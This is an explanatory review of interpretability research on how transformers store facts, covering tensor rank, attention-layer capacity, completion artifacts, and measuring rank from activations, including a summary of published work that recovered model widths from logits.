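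Ravfogel and colleagues caution that these results are only correlational, because they did not test whether the pretrained models use the information the probes extract. Some of the signal in the token embeddings may come from names, since a surname can suggest a country of birth.

A larger difficulty is that the scores are highest in later layers. The embedding table has no row for "Michael Jordan", so the model has to build his vector from several tokens. If that vector contains basketball, the weights of earlier layers must have helped put it there. The table is also small. In GPT-J, it has about 50,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, roughly 3% of the model's 6 billion parameters.

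Both accounts may therefore apply to large models. Early layers could act as an associative memory that writes a subject's attributes into its vector, and later layers could select among those attributes. This would fit Geva and colleagues' account, in which early MLP blocks do most of the subject enrichment.

### Splitting weights into rank-one parts

If the weights hold facts, researchers would like to recover the individual outer products. The matrix alone does not determine them, because it can be split into outer products in more than one way. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives one split, but with no more parts than the matrix's rank. The memory for France, Spain and Mexico is a 2 × 2 matrix, so the SVD would give at most two parts for its three facts.

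*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) avoids this limit by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one parts, whose number can be set higher than the matrix's dimensions. It then groups parts that are active together. An earlier method required a lot of computation because it had to optimize a full set of matrices for every component. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also uses more parts than the matrix's rank, and chooses them by their effects on the network's later computations.

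*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the output of a decomposed matrix as

y = Σ g(v·x) u

Each part reads the input x along a direction v and writes along a direction u. The number g depends on the surrounding text and is zero when the part is irrelevant to that text. In a memory for facts, v would correspond to the key and u to the value.

Applying this to factual recall could help distinguish the two accounts. An associative memory might have a part that matters for questions about France's language but not Spain's, while a selector should have parts that matter for questions about any country's language.

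### Telling the accounts apart in a large model

In two experiments on small transformers, the facts were in the part of the model that the researchers replaced. Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the subjects' embeddings and kept the MLP, while *MLPs are Hebbians* does the reverse. It starts with a one-layer transformer trained on facts about books and their authors, then replaces the MLP with one that stores a revised version of 10% of them. The edited model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing success, against 0.550 for the best existing editing method, and predicted other text almost as well as before. But the experiment's design determined where the facts were stored, because the transformer had learned to use a frozen MLP that already held them.

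Large models don't have a single MLP to swap, but researchers could run a version of the first experiment halfway through the network. They would write new answers for several relations into the vectors of many subjects, leave all later layers unchanged, and ask the model about each relation. If the later layers are general selectors, the model should give the new answers about as reliably as it gives its original ones.

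Hernandez and colleagues changed one attribute at a time in GPT-J and often succeeded, but they did not check the subject's other attributes. Huang and colleagues did check them, but could not fully separate some related attributes, such as country and language. The model may not store these attributes as separate components, or their methods may not have found the right directions.

Another test, which requires no intervention, would be to ask a model where little-known people were born and sort its wrong answers. If the subject's vector holds several places and the model picks the wrong one, many of the wrong answers should be places where the same person lived or died. If the errors come from interference between keys, the wrong answers should more often be the birthplaces of people with similar vectors. The relations need to have the same kind of answer, because otherwise a model could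 avoid the first type of error just by ruling out answers that aren't places.

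## The rank of a set of facts and of an attention layer

Estimates of how much a model can store usually count facts or bits. In *Paying Attention to Facts*, Wong instead measures a set of facts by the rank of its tensor. Wong also builds a tensor from the weights of an attention layer and asks whether the layer can memorize any set of facts whose rank is no higher than that of the layer's tensor.

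### The rank of eight facts

The tensor for the eight facts about Astrid, Bernard, Colin and the two countries contains eight 1s. A separate outer product can produce each 1, so the rank is at most 8.

Taking one relation at a time gives a tighter limit on the tensor's rank. All the subjects with the same answer can share an outer product, so the rank of a relation's matrix equals its number of different answers. *Tensor associated to a database* notes that this is also the number of hidden neurons a linear network would need to compute the relation. "Born in", "lives in" and "currency" have two answers each, so the rank of the whole tensor is at most 6. Taking one subject at a time also gives 6, because Astrid has two different answers and the other four subjects have one each.

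The actual rank is 5, because "born in" and "lives in" have the same answers for Bernard and Colin. With a, b and c for the three people and M and S for the countries, the tensor is the sum of

- (a + b) ⊗ (born + lives) ⊗ S
- c ⊗ (born + lives) ⊗ M
- a ⊗ lives ⊗ (M − S)
- M ⊗ currency ⊗ ringgit
- S ⊗ currency ⊗ dollar

The top line gives Singapore as the birthplace and home of both Astrid and Bernard. This is wrong for Astrid's home, so the third line subtracts Singapore and adds Malaysia.

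Four outer products would not be enough. Each one contains a single matrix of relations by objects, and choosing a subject only scales that matrix. The slices for the five subjects would then all be mixtures of the same four matrices, so they could not be linearly independent. But the slices are linearly independent, because only Malaysia's contains the ringgit, only Singapore's contains the dollar, only Colin's has Malaysia as a birthplace, and the remaining two, Astrid's and Bernard's, are not multiples of each other.

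### Rank compared with a count of facts

*Tensors and Factual Recall in Language Models* argues that some databases have patterns that make them easier to memorize than others, which a count of facts doesn't capture. For example, the birthplaces of 100 people count as 100 facts whether everyone was born in Singapore or each person was born in a different city, but their rank is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

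Models may benefit from only some of these patterns. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language models generally memorize redundant facts (those that follow from other facts) no more efficiently than unrelated ones. The models save capacity only in special cases, such as when the related facts have the same direction and structure.

A similar distinction applies to tensor rank. If 100 people live in 100 different cities and each works in their home city, these 200 facts have a rank of only 100, because one outer product can cover both a person's home and workplace. For 100 married couples, with one fact naming each wife's husband and another naming each husband's wife, the rank is 200 even though half of the facts follow from the other half, because the slices for the 200 subjects are linearly independent.

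For a set of random facts, the rank and the number of facts give nearly the same information. Across the 548 random databases in Wong's experiment, the number of triples was roughly 1.8 times the limit calculated from slices.

### Effective rank

Even the exact rank can overstate what a model has to store. The tensor contains a row of zeros for "Malaysia was born in", so a model that reproduced it exactly would have to give no answer to that prompt. Researchers rarely train or test models on meaningless prompts like this one, because there are far too many of them. A tensor is enough if it gives the right answers to the meaningful questions, whatever its other entries are. Wong defines the effective rank of a database as the lowest rank of any such tensor.

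In Wong's example, five facts have different subjects and different relations but the same object, v. If rows are subjects and columns are relations, the facts form a 5 × 5 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which has rank 5. But only one relation makes sense for each subject, so the other 20 entries can take any value. Setting them all to 1 gives a matrix of rank 1, which corresponds to a model that gets all five facts right by always answering v.

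The effective rank can also equal the rank. For the eight facts about Astrid and the others, both are 5. The questions about the three people already require rank 3, and the ringgit and the dollar, which are never answers to those questions, each add 1.

Wong found no good theoretical limits for effective rank and did not use it in the experiment, but expects the slice limit to considerably overestimate the rank a model needs.

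### The tensor of an attention layer

Wong's model has one attention layer and no MLP, and it does not rescale its vectors or encode the positions of tokens. Every subject, relation and object is a single token. The prompt is a subject k followed by a relation q, and the logit of object v is

L(k, q, v) = E(q, v) + Σₕ [αₕ Vₕ(k, v) + (1 − αₕ) Vₕ(q, v)]

E(q, v) is the direct effect of the relation's embedding on the logit. The table Vₕ lists how much head h raises each logit for each token it reads. The weight αₕ is the share of the head's attention on the subject, and it can differ for every pair of k and q. The head's query and key matrices determine αₕ, and its value and output matrices determine Vₕ. Calculating L for every subject, relation and object gives a tensor of the same shape as the database's.

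Wong constructs a single head that answers all six questions about where the three people were born and live. It gives half its attention to each token, and E is zero. The table shows V.

| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

For "Bernard lives in", the logits are half of (0, 4) plus half of (2, 0), which equals (1, 2), so the answer is Singapore. For "Astrid lives in", the logits are (1, 0), so the answer is Malaysia.

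Chughtai and colleagues found votes of this kind in Pythia. The head answers both questions about Astrid correctly even though her row contains only zeros, because each relation has a default answer that happens to be right for her. Searching the table for where the head stores Astrid's birthplace would therefore be misleading. The rank-2 table produces a tensor of rank 3.

### A proved limit and an assumed one

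Let d_vo be the width of a head's value and output matrices, which limits the rank of its table V. For any one relation, the head's contribution is a matrix product that includes V, so its rank is at most d_vo. The rank of a tensor is at most the sum of the ranks of its slices, so H heads and R relations contribute at most H·d_vo·R. E is the same for every subject and adds no more than d_model, the width of the residual stream. This proves that

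rank(L) ≤ d_model + H·d_vo·R

R belongs to the database rather than the model, so the limit on a layer's rank depends on the facts it has to store.

Wong also gives a "lower bound":

d_model + H·d_vo ≤ rank(L)

The formula d_model + H·d_vo for the layer's rank is an estimate and has no proof. It assumes that every head contributes to at least one relation, and that training makes the contributions of E and the heads overlap as little as possible. The formula fails for some layers, such as one whose weights are all zero, which has rank zero. The assumption about E also fails when there are few relations, because E has one row per relation and so its rank cannot exceed the number of relations, R. For a layer with a stream of width 6, two heads with d_vo = 3 and a database of three relations, the estimate is 12 and the proved upper limit is 24.

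The same expression appears in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2024), which proves that a one-layer attention-only model with H heads of width d_h can memorize at least H·d_h + d_model associations between a prompt and its next token. This supports using the expression as a rough measure of capacity, but not as a bound on rank, because the theorem counts associations. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In the paper's experiments, trained models memorized more than the theorem guarantees.

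### Why the value-output width matters more

Neither of Wong's formulas includes d_qk, the width of the query and key matrices. These matrices only have to score each token that a head might read, while the value and output matrices have to supply the content of the answer. In the example with Astrid, the query and key matrices could be all zeros, which would give the tokens equal scores and therefore equal attention.

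A layer could therefore gain capacity without more parameters. Outside the embeddings, Wong's model has

2·H·d_model·(d_vo + d_qk)

parameters. With a stream of width 6 and two heads in which both widths are 3, this is 144. Raising d_vo to 5 and lowering d_qk to 1 leaves the total at 144 but raises the estimated rank from 12 to 16.

The query and key matrices can still help to store facts. Suppose we add Diana, who was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore, the reverse of Astrid. A single head that attends equally to every position cannot get both people's facts right, because Astrid's facts require "born in" to favour Singapore more than "lives in" does, and Diana's require the opposite.

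Varying the attention solves this. Suppose both relations favour Singapore by 2 logits and both names favour Malaysia by 2. If the head gives 90% of its attention to Astrid's name and 10% to the relation at "lives in", Malaysia's logit is higher by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. If it gives her name only 10% at "born in", Singapore's logit is higher by 1.6. For Diana, the weights must be reversed. The attention weights then hold part of the facts, but a query-key width of 1 is enough to produce them. Dana and colleagues' proof also requires only query-key matrices of rank 1.

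Wong's trained layers mostly fit this account. At the same total width, layers with a larger d_vo memorized more. But increasing d_qk also helped when d_vo was small, which the formulas do not explain. When Dana and colleagues widened all of a head's matrices together, the number of memorized associations grew roughly with the square of the width. They attribute this to more flexible attention patterns rather than higher rank. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites another capacity result that does include the query-key width.

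Larger models show a similar difference between the two widths. *Loki* (2024) finds that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B, value vectors use nearly all of their dimensions, while keys and queries use far fewer. In *Thin Keys, Full Values* (2026), Yao, Chen and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The one with a quarter of the usual query-key width reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.3 for the other.

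Those results concern text prediction in general, but Yao and colleagues ran a test closer to factual recall. They cut the key width of Mistral-7B to a quarter and retrained its query and key matrices. The reduced model scored 54.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 55.7% for the full model after the same retraining. On grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 25.8%, compared with 29.9% for the full model.

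### How argmax and softmax change rank

A model's answer is usually the token with the highest logit. Picking it applies the argmax function, which replaces the highest number in each row with 1 and the others with 0, and this can change the rank enormously. Comparing the rank of a layer with that of a database ignores this step, because it assumes that the layer itself has to reproduce the database's tensor.

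If a matrix has rank 1, all its rows are multiples of one row. Leaving ties aside, the highest number in a row can be in only two columns, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones, so the rank after argmax is at most 2. An n × n matrix of rank 2 can have rank n after argmax. Wong proves this by placing n different points on a circle of radius 1 and filling the matrix with their dot products. The points have two coordinates, so the matrix has rank 2. The dot product of a point with itself is 1, and with any other point it is less than 1. The highest number in each row is therefore on the diagonal, and argmax gives the identity matrix, which has rank n.

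For example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give the matrix

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Question 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows are the first two with their signs reversed, so the rank is 2, but each question has a different top answer.

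For softmax, the proof multiplies the same matrix by a large number c, which does not change its rank. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so if c is large enough, the diagonal entry of each row exceeds the sum of the other entries in that row. Any matrix with this property has full rank. In the four-point example, the right answer has a probability of 53% when c = 1 and 91% when c = 3.

When there are many possible answers, neighbouring points on the circle are closer together, so the logits must be much larger. With 100 answers, c must be about 400 for the right answer to have a probability of 50%, and about 1,800 for 95%. Wong considers such extreme logits unlikely in real attention layers.

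Related results on knowledge graphs show that ranking answers correctly can take much shorter vectors than reproducing their probabilities. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (2017) notes that a factorization only has to match the sign rank of the facts, which is the lowest rank of any matrix that is positive for true facts and negative for false ones. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, prove that if no question has more than c right answers, vectors of 2c + 1 numbers are enough to score every right answer above every wrong one. With one right answer per question, three numbers are enough, but matching the target probabilities exactly takes at least 999 if there are 1,000 different answers.

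Badreddine and colleagues warn that training may not find these compact solutions. When they replaced the usual softmax with a mixture of several softmaxes, which removes the rank limit, rankings improved on average on the three larger graphs they tested.

### The memorization experiment

Wong limits the distortion by counting a prediction as correct only if the right answer's probability reaches a threshold. The experiment used 548 random databases of up to 200 triples each, and 364 attention layers with one to four heads and a stream width of up to six. Wong drew 3,947 random pairs of a database and a layer, trained the layer in each pair on its database for up to 2,000 epochs, and measured its accuracy on the same facts.

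| Condition for a correct prediction | Database rank that a layer could memorize, compared with its own rank |
|---|---|
| Highest logit | Up to 80 for layers of rank 10 or less |
| Probability of at least 75% | About 3–4 times as high |
| Probability of at least 95% | About 1–2 times as high |
| Probability of at least 99% | Lower |

A threshold of 50% gave almost the same results as argmax. At every threshold, layers with a higher estimated rank memorized more.

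Wong compared bounds on the ranks, not the ranks themselves. For each database, Wong used the upper bound calculated from slices, which may be well above the rank and even further above the effective rank. For each layer, Wong used the unproved lower bound, which depends only on the layer's widths and number of heads. A ratio near 1 at the 95% threshold therefore does not show that a layer's rank equals that of the largest database it can memorize. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no independent reason to choose 95%. Wong acknowledges that the failures at 99% may be partly due to too little training.

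The experiment shows that layers with more or wider heads memorize larger databases, but not that rank predicts success better than simpler measures, such as the number of triples and parameters. To test this directly, one could train the same layer on databases with equal numbers of facts but different ranks.

### Completion artifacts

A model will answer a prompt even if its training doesn't determine the answer. Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, calls any tensor that fits the training prompts a completion. A completion's artifacts are the entries that give a high probability to a sentence absent from the training data.

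Suppose a model learns "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese". For the object "cheese", these facts form a 2 × 2 matrix with two 1s on the diagonal, which has rank 2. Filling in the other two entries with 1s lowers the rank to 1. The model then also completes "mouse eat" and "mice eats" with "cheese", which is probably what a user who typed either phrase would want. Suppose instead that the model learns that Jack and Jill are siblings, and that Jane and John are siblings. The matrix is the same, but the two added entries now say that Jack and John are siblings, and that Jane and Jill are, which may be false. The matrix alone doesn't distinguish the useful generalization from the possible hallucination, so only further training data could rule out the false entries.

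Wong trained a small attention-only model on each of 400 random datasets and counted the artifacts, which are untrained triples that the model gave a probability of at least 95%. The models produced 5 to 20 artifacts for every training triple. In another experiment, 165 models of different sizes learned the same 29 triples. Smaller models produced more artifacts, but even the larger ones produced more than ten for every training triple. Low rank therefore encourages artifacts but is not necessary for them. The counts cover every possible pair of tokens, including pairs that do not form a question, so they are not rates of false facts.

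The way models are trained may explain why artifacts also occur in larger models. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied a one-layer attention model with separate value and output matrices. They proved that, under certain conditions, training this model favours a combined matrix with a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and a common substitute for rank. If the model has a single combined matrix, training favours one with a low sum of squared entries.

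Suppose Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris, but the training data does not mention Raul's languages:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is lowest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's French. The nuclear norm is lowest at x = 1, where it is 2, compared with about 2.24 at x = 0. Both versions of the model can represent the same solutions, so the preference comes from training rather than limited capacity. In an experiment with 80 subjects, both versions memorized the training facts, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing ones.

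They also fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The training data included one attribute, such as a city, for every person, but a second attribute paired with it, such as a language, for only a fifth of them. The researchers then ranked ten candidates for each missing attribute, with 0 as the top position. A model that had learned only which kind of answer to give would place the right one at 2 on average. For real pairings of cities and languages, the average was between 0 and 0.13. For invented pairings, such as sports with types of music, it was below 2 in 17 of 20 cases. The models had therefore usually learned the invented pairings too, though less reliably than the real ones.

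Besides producing completion artifacts, a model may make false statements because it failed to learn a fact or because it repeats an error in its training data. To reduce artifacts, Wong suggests training models to output a special "unsupported" token after some prompts that the data does not cover. Wong has not tested this, and it could also suppress useful generalizations.

### From toy layers to language models

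Wong's programme consists of two papers and a series of blog posts, all written by Wong alone. *Tensors and Factual Recall in Language Models* describes the results as preliminary and limited to very simple models and synthetic data. In the same paper, Wong writes that there is probably a better measure of a database's size than the number of facts, but that the tensor approach has not yet produced one.

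The largest gap is that the formula for L does not cover MLP blocks, which play a major role in factual recall according to most evidence from trained language models. Dana and colleagues compared an attention-only model with one that had an MLP and the same number of parameters. The attention-only model memorized more, but they attribute this to the difficulty of training the MLP and suggest that MLPs have the greater capacity in large models.

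Real prompts are also longer than two tokens, and names often consist of several tokens. Even for two-token prompts, the tensor for GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have 125 trillion entries. Wong therefore proposes studying smaller parts of the tensor in larger models.

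## Whether rank can be recovered from activations

Wong's experiment compared formulas for rank, not ranks measured in trained models. A measured rank would be useful because, unlike a neuron's activation, it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. "Rank" can mean any of four quantities, and whether researchers can measure it depends on which one they mean.

### Four quantities called rank

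Suppose we run a model on many prompts such as "The capital of France is" and record its activations. The table lists four things whose rank we might want to know. "Width" is the number of coordinates in the residual stream.

| Object | Contents | Upper limit on its rank | Fast way to compute the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix of hidden states | One row per prompt, one column per coordinate | Number of prompts, width | Yes |
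| Relation map | The matrix W that takes a subject's vector to the final vector | Width | Yes |
| Logit matrix | One row per prompt, one column per token | Number of prompts, width | Yes |
| Logit tensor | One logit for each subject, relation and object | Width times number of relations | None known |

The logit matrix is the matrix of final hidden states multiplied by the unembedding, so its rank cannot exceed the model's width, however large the vocabulary is. The same limit applies to each relation's slice of the logit tensor, which is also a logit matrix. The rank of the whole tensor is at most the sum of the ranks of its slices, so for 47 relations in GPT-J, which has a width of 4,096, it is at most 47 × 4,096 = 192,512.

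The number of prompts limits the rank that can be measured, because a matrix with 24 rows has a rank of at most 24. A researcher who tests 24 capitals and finds a rank of 24 learns only that no row is an exact linear combination of the others.

Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, matches "rank" to the number of arguments a relation takes, which is a different sense from matrix rank. The relation in "Astrid gives Bernard a book" has three arguments. Kobrosly selects groups of k tokens, computes a determinant from each group's hidden states, and checks how consistent its sign is across groups. In Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, groups of tokens from the same relation differed most from scrambled groups when k equalled the number of arguments, which ranged from three to six. The researcher chooses k, and a relation with three arguments could have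 a map of any matrix rank.

### Rank under a change of basis

Let H be a matrix of hidden states. To describe the same states in new coordinates, we multiply H by an invertible matrix A. If H is a sum of r outer products uᵢvᵢᵀ, then HA is the sum of the r outer products uᵢ(Aᵀvᵢ)ᵀ, so the change of coordinates cannot raise the rank. It cannot lower the rank either, because multiplying by A⁻¹ would then raise it.

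Suppose two prompts give the hidden states (1, 0) and (2, 0), which form the rows of a matrix. Only the first coordinate is active, and the matrix has rank 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the rows to about (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 1.41). Both coordinates are now active, but the second row is still twice the first, so the rank is still 1.

Tensors behave the same way. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, notes that applying a matrix to one index of a tensor only multiplies the vectors in that position of each outer product. The number of outer products stays the same.

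This holds for exact rank, but measured data always contains some noise. A change of basis that stretches some directions more than others can make weak directions look strong. Rotations avoid this problem because they leave all singular values unchanged.

### Singular values in noisy data

The rows (4, 0, 2), (0, 4, 2) and (4, 4, 4) form a matrix of rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the first two. Suppose measurement errors of up to 0.1 turn them into (4.1, 0, 1.9), (−0.1, 4.1, 2.0) and (4.0, 3.9, 4.1). No row is now an exact combination of the others, so the exact rank is 3. The singular values still show the original structure:

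| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 8.49 | 4.00 | 0 |
| With noise | 8.49 | 4.15 | 0.14 |

The first singular value of the noisy matrix is about twice the second, and the second is 29 times the third. A common rule cuts off the singular values where the ratio between neighbors is largest, which gives a numerical rank of 2.

Noise cannot change any singular value by more than the largest singular value of the noise, which is 0.17 here. The value of 4.15 must therefore come mostly from the signal, but noise alone could account for the 0.14. A real third direction with a strength of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from noise. The rule also needs a clear gap between singular values, but in many measured matrices they decline smoothly.

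### Recovering a model's width from its logits

The gap between singular values is very clear in a matrix of a language model's logit vectors. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this gap to find the width of models without access to their weights. They sent random prompts to a model, stacked the logit vectors it returned into a matrix, and looked for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values.

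| Model | True width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The method needs more prompts than the model has dimensions. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, Pythia 1.4B's logit matrix had no small singular values, so its rank was just the number of prompts.

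Commercial services did not return full logit vectors, but some let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this feature to reconstruct the logits. For less than $20, they confirmed that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The result for GPT-2 Small shows how numerical rank depends on precision. The exact rank of its final hidden states is 768, but at the default precision they seemed to occupy only 757 dimensions. When the researchers ran the model with 64-bit numbers, all 768 dimensions appeared, though about a dozen of the singular values were much smaller than the rest.

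The same calculation recovers the unembedding only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. An outsider can therefore learn how many dimensions the final layer uses, but not what any coordinate is.

We can learn little from this rank about which facts a model represents. Two models of width 4,096 will normally both have rank 4,096, even if only one represents any facts about capitals. The rank may also overstate how much the hidden states vary. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) distinguishes the linear span, which singular values measure, from the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent values needed to specify a state. For example, the points (t, t², t³) form a curve that one number describes, but they span all three dimensions. If a model passed its information through a narrow nonlinear layer, the bottleneck might not be visible in the span.

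### Logits over longer sequences

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a larger matrix whose rank can exceed the model's width. Each row is a "history", the beginning of a text. Each column combines a "future", a possible continuation, with one token. Each entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit. Width limits the rank of the columns for any one future, so the limit for 10,000 futures is 10,000 times as high.

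This matrix contains exactly the entries of a logit tensor if the histories are subjects, the futures are phrases such as "has its capital in", and the tokens are objects. Golowich and colleagues instead took up to 10,000 histories and futures from ordinary text, computer code and mathematics, and kept 50 tokens for each future.

The singular values followed a power law with no sharp gap, the i-th value being roughly proportional to i^(−α). The best rank-r approximation leaves a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the later singular values. If α is above ½, this sum stays finite as the matrix grows, so a fixed rank can reach a given relative accuracy at any matrix size. If α is below ½, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size.

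For OLMo 7B, α was about 0.536. It was also slightly above ½ for most of the other trained models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. For OLMo 1B before training, α was about 0.374. Low rank in this sense therefore comes from training and appears early.

But an exponent so close to ½ is weak evidence for a small rank. If the power law held exactly as the matrices grew, the relative error would shrink as r^(−0.036), so halving the error would take a rank about 230 million times as high.

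Better evidence comes from predicting text. Golowich and colleagues approximated one prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. They then generated a continuation by applying the same weights to the model's logits for those other prompts. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were, even when the other prompts were shuffled, meaningless tokens. However, finding the weights required running the model on the original prompt followed by various futures.

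They also proved what exact low rank would imply. A language model has rank d in this sense if and only if an equivalent model exists with a state x of d numbers, in which every token multiplies x by its own matrix and the logits are a linear function of x. (The matrices may also depend on the token's position.) If a single token r expressed the relation, the logits for a subject with state x would be

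B Aᵣ x

where Aᵣ is that token's matrix and B turns the state into logits. This would make the linear-map account true for every relation expressed in this way. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops the same idea, and points out that logits have much more of this structure than the probabilities computed from them. But real models have only approximately low rank, and Golowich and colleagues leave open whether their theory extends to that case.

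### Where to truncate a relation map

A measured relation map usually has full rank, so researchers choose the rank at which to truncate it by testing which ranks work. Hernandez and colleagues did this for each relation when they edited subject representations in GPT-J.

In small transformers, the rank cutoff can be compared with a theoretical prediction. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, attribute swaps worked best at a rank close to the smallest embedding dimension that lets the model learn its facts. Theory predicts that this dimension is of order R log N for N subjects and R relations.

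In the theoretical construction, each relation's answers occupy a separate block that is only 1/R of the subject's vector. A best truncation near the full dimension therefore suggests that the trained model's relations overlap. It does not mean that one relation needs that many dimensions of its own. The best truncation also measures usefulness, since it depends on how the researchers score a swap and how well they estimated the map.

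### Limits on the rank of the logit tensor

No comparable procedure exists for the logit tensor. Finding a tensor's rank is NP-hard, and *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) shows that this holds whether the vectors contain rational, real or complex numbers. Wong notes that even approximating the rank is NP-hard. Unlike a matrix's rank, a tensor's rank can also depend on which of these kinds of numbers is allowed. *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (2016) proves that finding the rank over the real numbers is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

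These results concern the worst case, and the rank of some tensors is easy to find. Any sum of outer products that equals the tensor gives an upper limit on its rank. A flattening merges two of the tensor's indices to form a matrix, and the rank of that matrix is a lower limit. This is because a three-way outer product a ⊗ b ⊗ c flattens to the outer product of a with a vector of the entries of b ⊗ c, so a sum of r outer products flattens to a matrix of rank r or less.

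The eight facts about Astrid and the others have three flattenings:

| Rows | Columns | Size | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Relation and object | 5 × 12 | 5 |
| Relations | Subject and object | 3 × 20 | 3 |
| Objects | Subject and relation | 4 × 15 | 4 |

The highest of these, 5, equals the tensor's rank. A flattening's rank cannot exceed its number of rows, so for a larger database with 1,000 subjects, 50 relations and 1,000 objects, flattenings cannot show that the tensor's rank is above 1,000, even though it might be many times higher.

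Noise causes a further problem. The distance from a rank-3 matrix to the nearest rank-2 matrix is its third singular value, so sufficiently small noise cannot hide the difference. A tensor of rank 3 can have tensors of rank 2 arbitrarily close to it. For a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the tensor

a ⊗ a ⊗ b + a ⊗ b ⊗ a + b ⊗ a ⊗ a

has rank 3. But n times the difference between (a + b/n) ⊗ (a + b/n) ⊗ (a + b/n) and a ⊗ a ⊗ a has rank 2, and no entry differs from the first tensor by more than 1/n. With n = 100, measurements accurate to 0.01 could not separate the two. The smallest rank that such approximations can achieve is the border rank.

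### A small embedding for a high-rank set of facts

Behaviour alone does not determine the rank either, because taking the highest-scoring answer can greatly increase rank. For example, the construction in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* needs embeddings of only 577 numbers for 4,096 subjects and eight relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different answer, so its slice of the fact tensor has one 1 in each row and column and a rank of 4,096. The rank of the whole tensor is therefore between 4,096 and 8 × 4,096 = 32,768. For N subjects and R relations, the paper gives a worst-case rank of order NR, compared with an embedding dimension of order R log N.

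The embedding dimension is how many numbers the model stores for each subject, whereas tensor rank is the number of terms in a particular kind of sum. Each term is the product of one number for the subject, one for the relation and one for the object. A transformer with a nonlinear MLP is not restricted to sums of this form.

The construction requires a nonlinear step after attention, because attention only adds the two input vectors. If every later step were linear, the logits would be the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the relation, so the relation could not select one of the subject's answers. The MLP's ReLUs make the selection, leaving only the 72-number code for the right answer.

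Suppose the model then scores each possible answer by the dot product of that answer's code with this one. The right answer gets the highest score, 72. Because the codes have 72 numbers, each relation's logits have rank at most 72, and the logit tensor has rank at most 8 × 72 = 576. Applying argmax to the logits gives the fact tensor, whose rank is at least 4,096.

Another model, if wide enough, could reproduce the fact tensor directly in its logits and give the same answers. A test that records only whether answers are right or wrong could not distinguish the two models.

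### When a tensor's factors are unique

Researchers may care less about the rank than about the individual outer products, which might correspond to meaningful components. For matrices, researchers cannot identify these products from the data, because different sets of outer products can have the same sum. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the outer product of (1, 0) with itself plus that of (0, 1) with itself. It is also half the outer product of (1, 1) with itself plus half that of (1, −1) with itself.

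A third index can remove this ambiguity. Suppose one slice has a 1 in its top left corner, another has a 1 in its bottom right corner, and all other entries are 0. The same vectors must fit both slices, and only their weights can change. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can do this, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) cannot, because no weighted sum of their outer products with themselves has a single 1 in one corner and 0s elsewhere.

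Kruskal's theorem, from 1977, gives a general condition under which this works. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest number k such that every k vectors from the list are linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have Kruskal rank 2. Adding (2, 0) lowers it to 1, because (2, 0) is a multiple of (1, 0), although the ordinary rank is still 2.

Suppose a tensor is a sum of r outer products, and the vectors in the three positions have Kruskal ranks k₁, k₂ and k₃. If

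k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the tensor has rank r, and no other sum of r outer products gives the same tensor, apart from reordering the terms or moving a scale factor between vectors in a term. In the two-slice example, r = 2 and all three Kruskal ranks are 2, so the condition holds with 6 on both sides.

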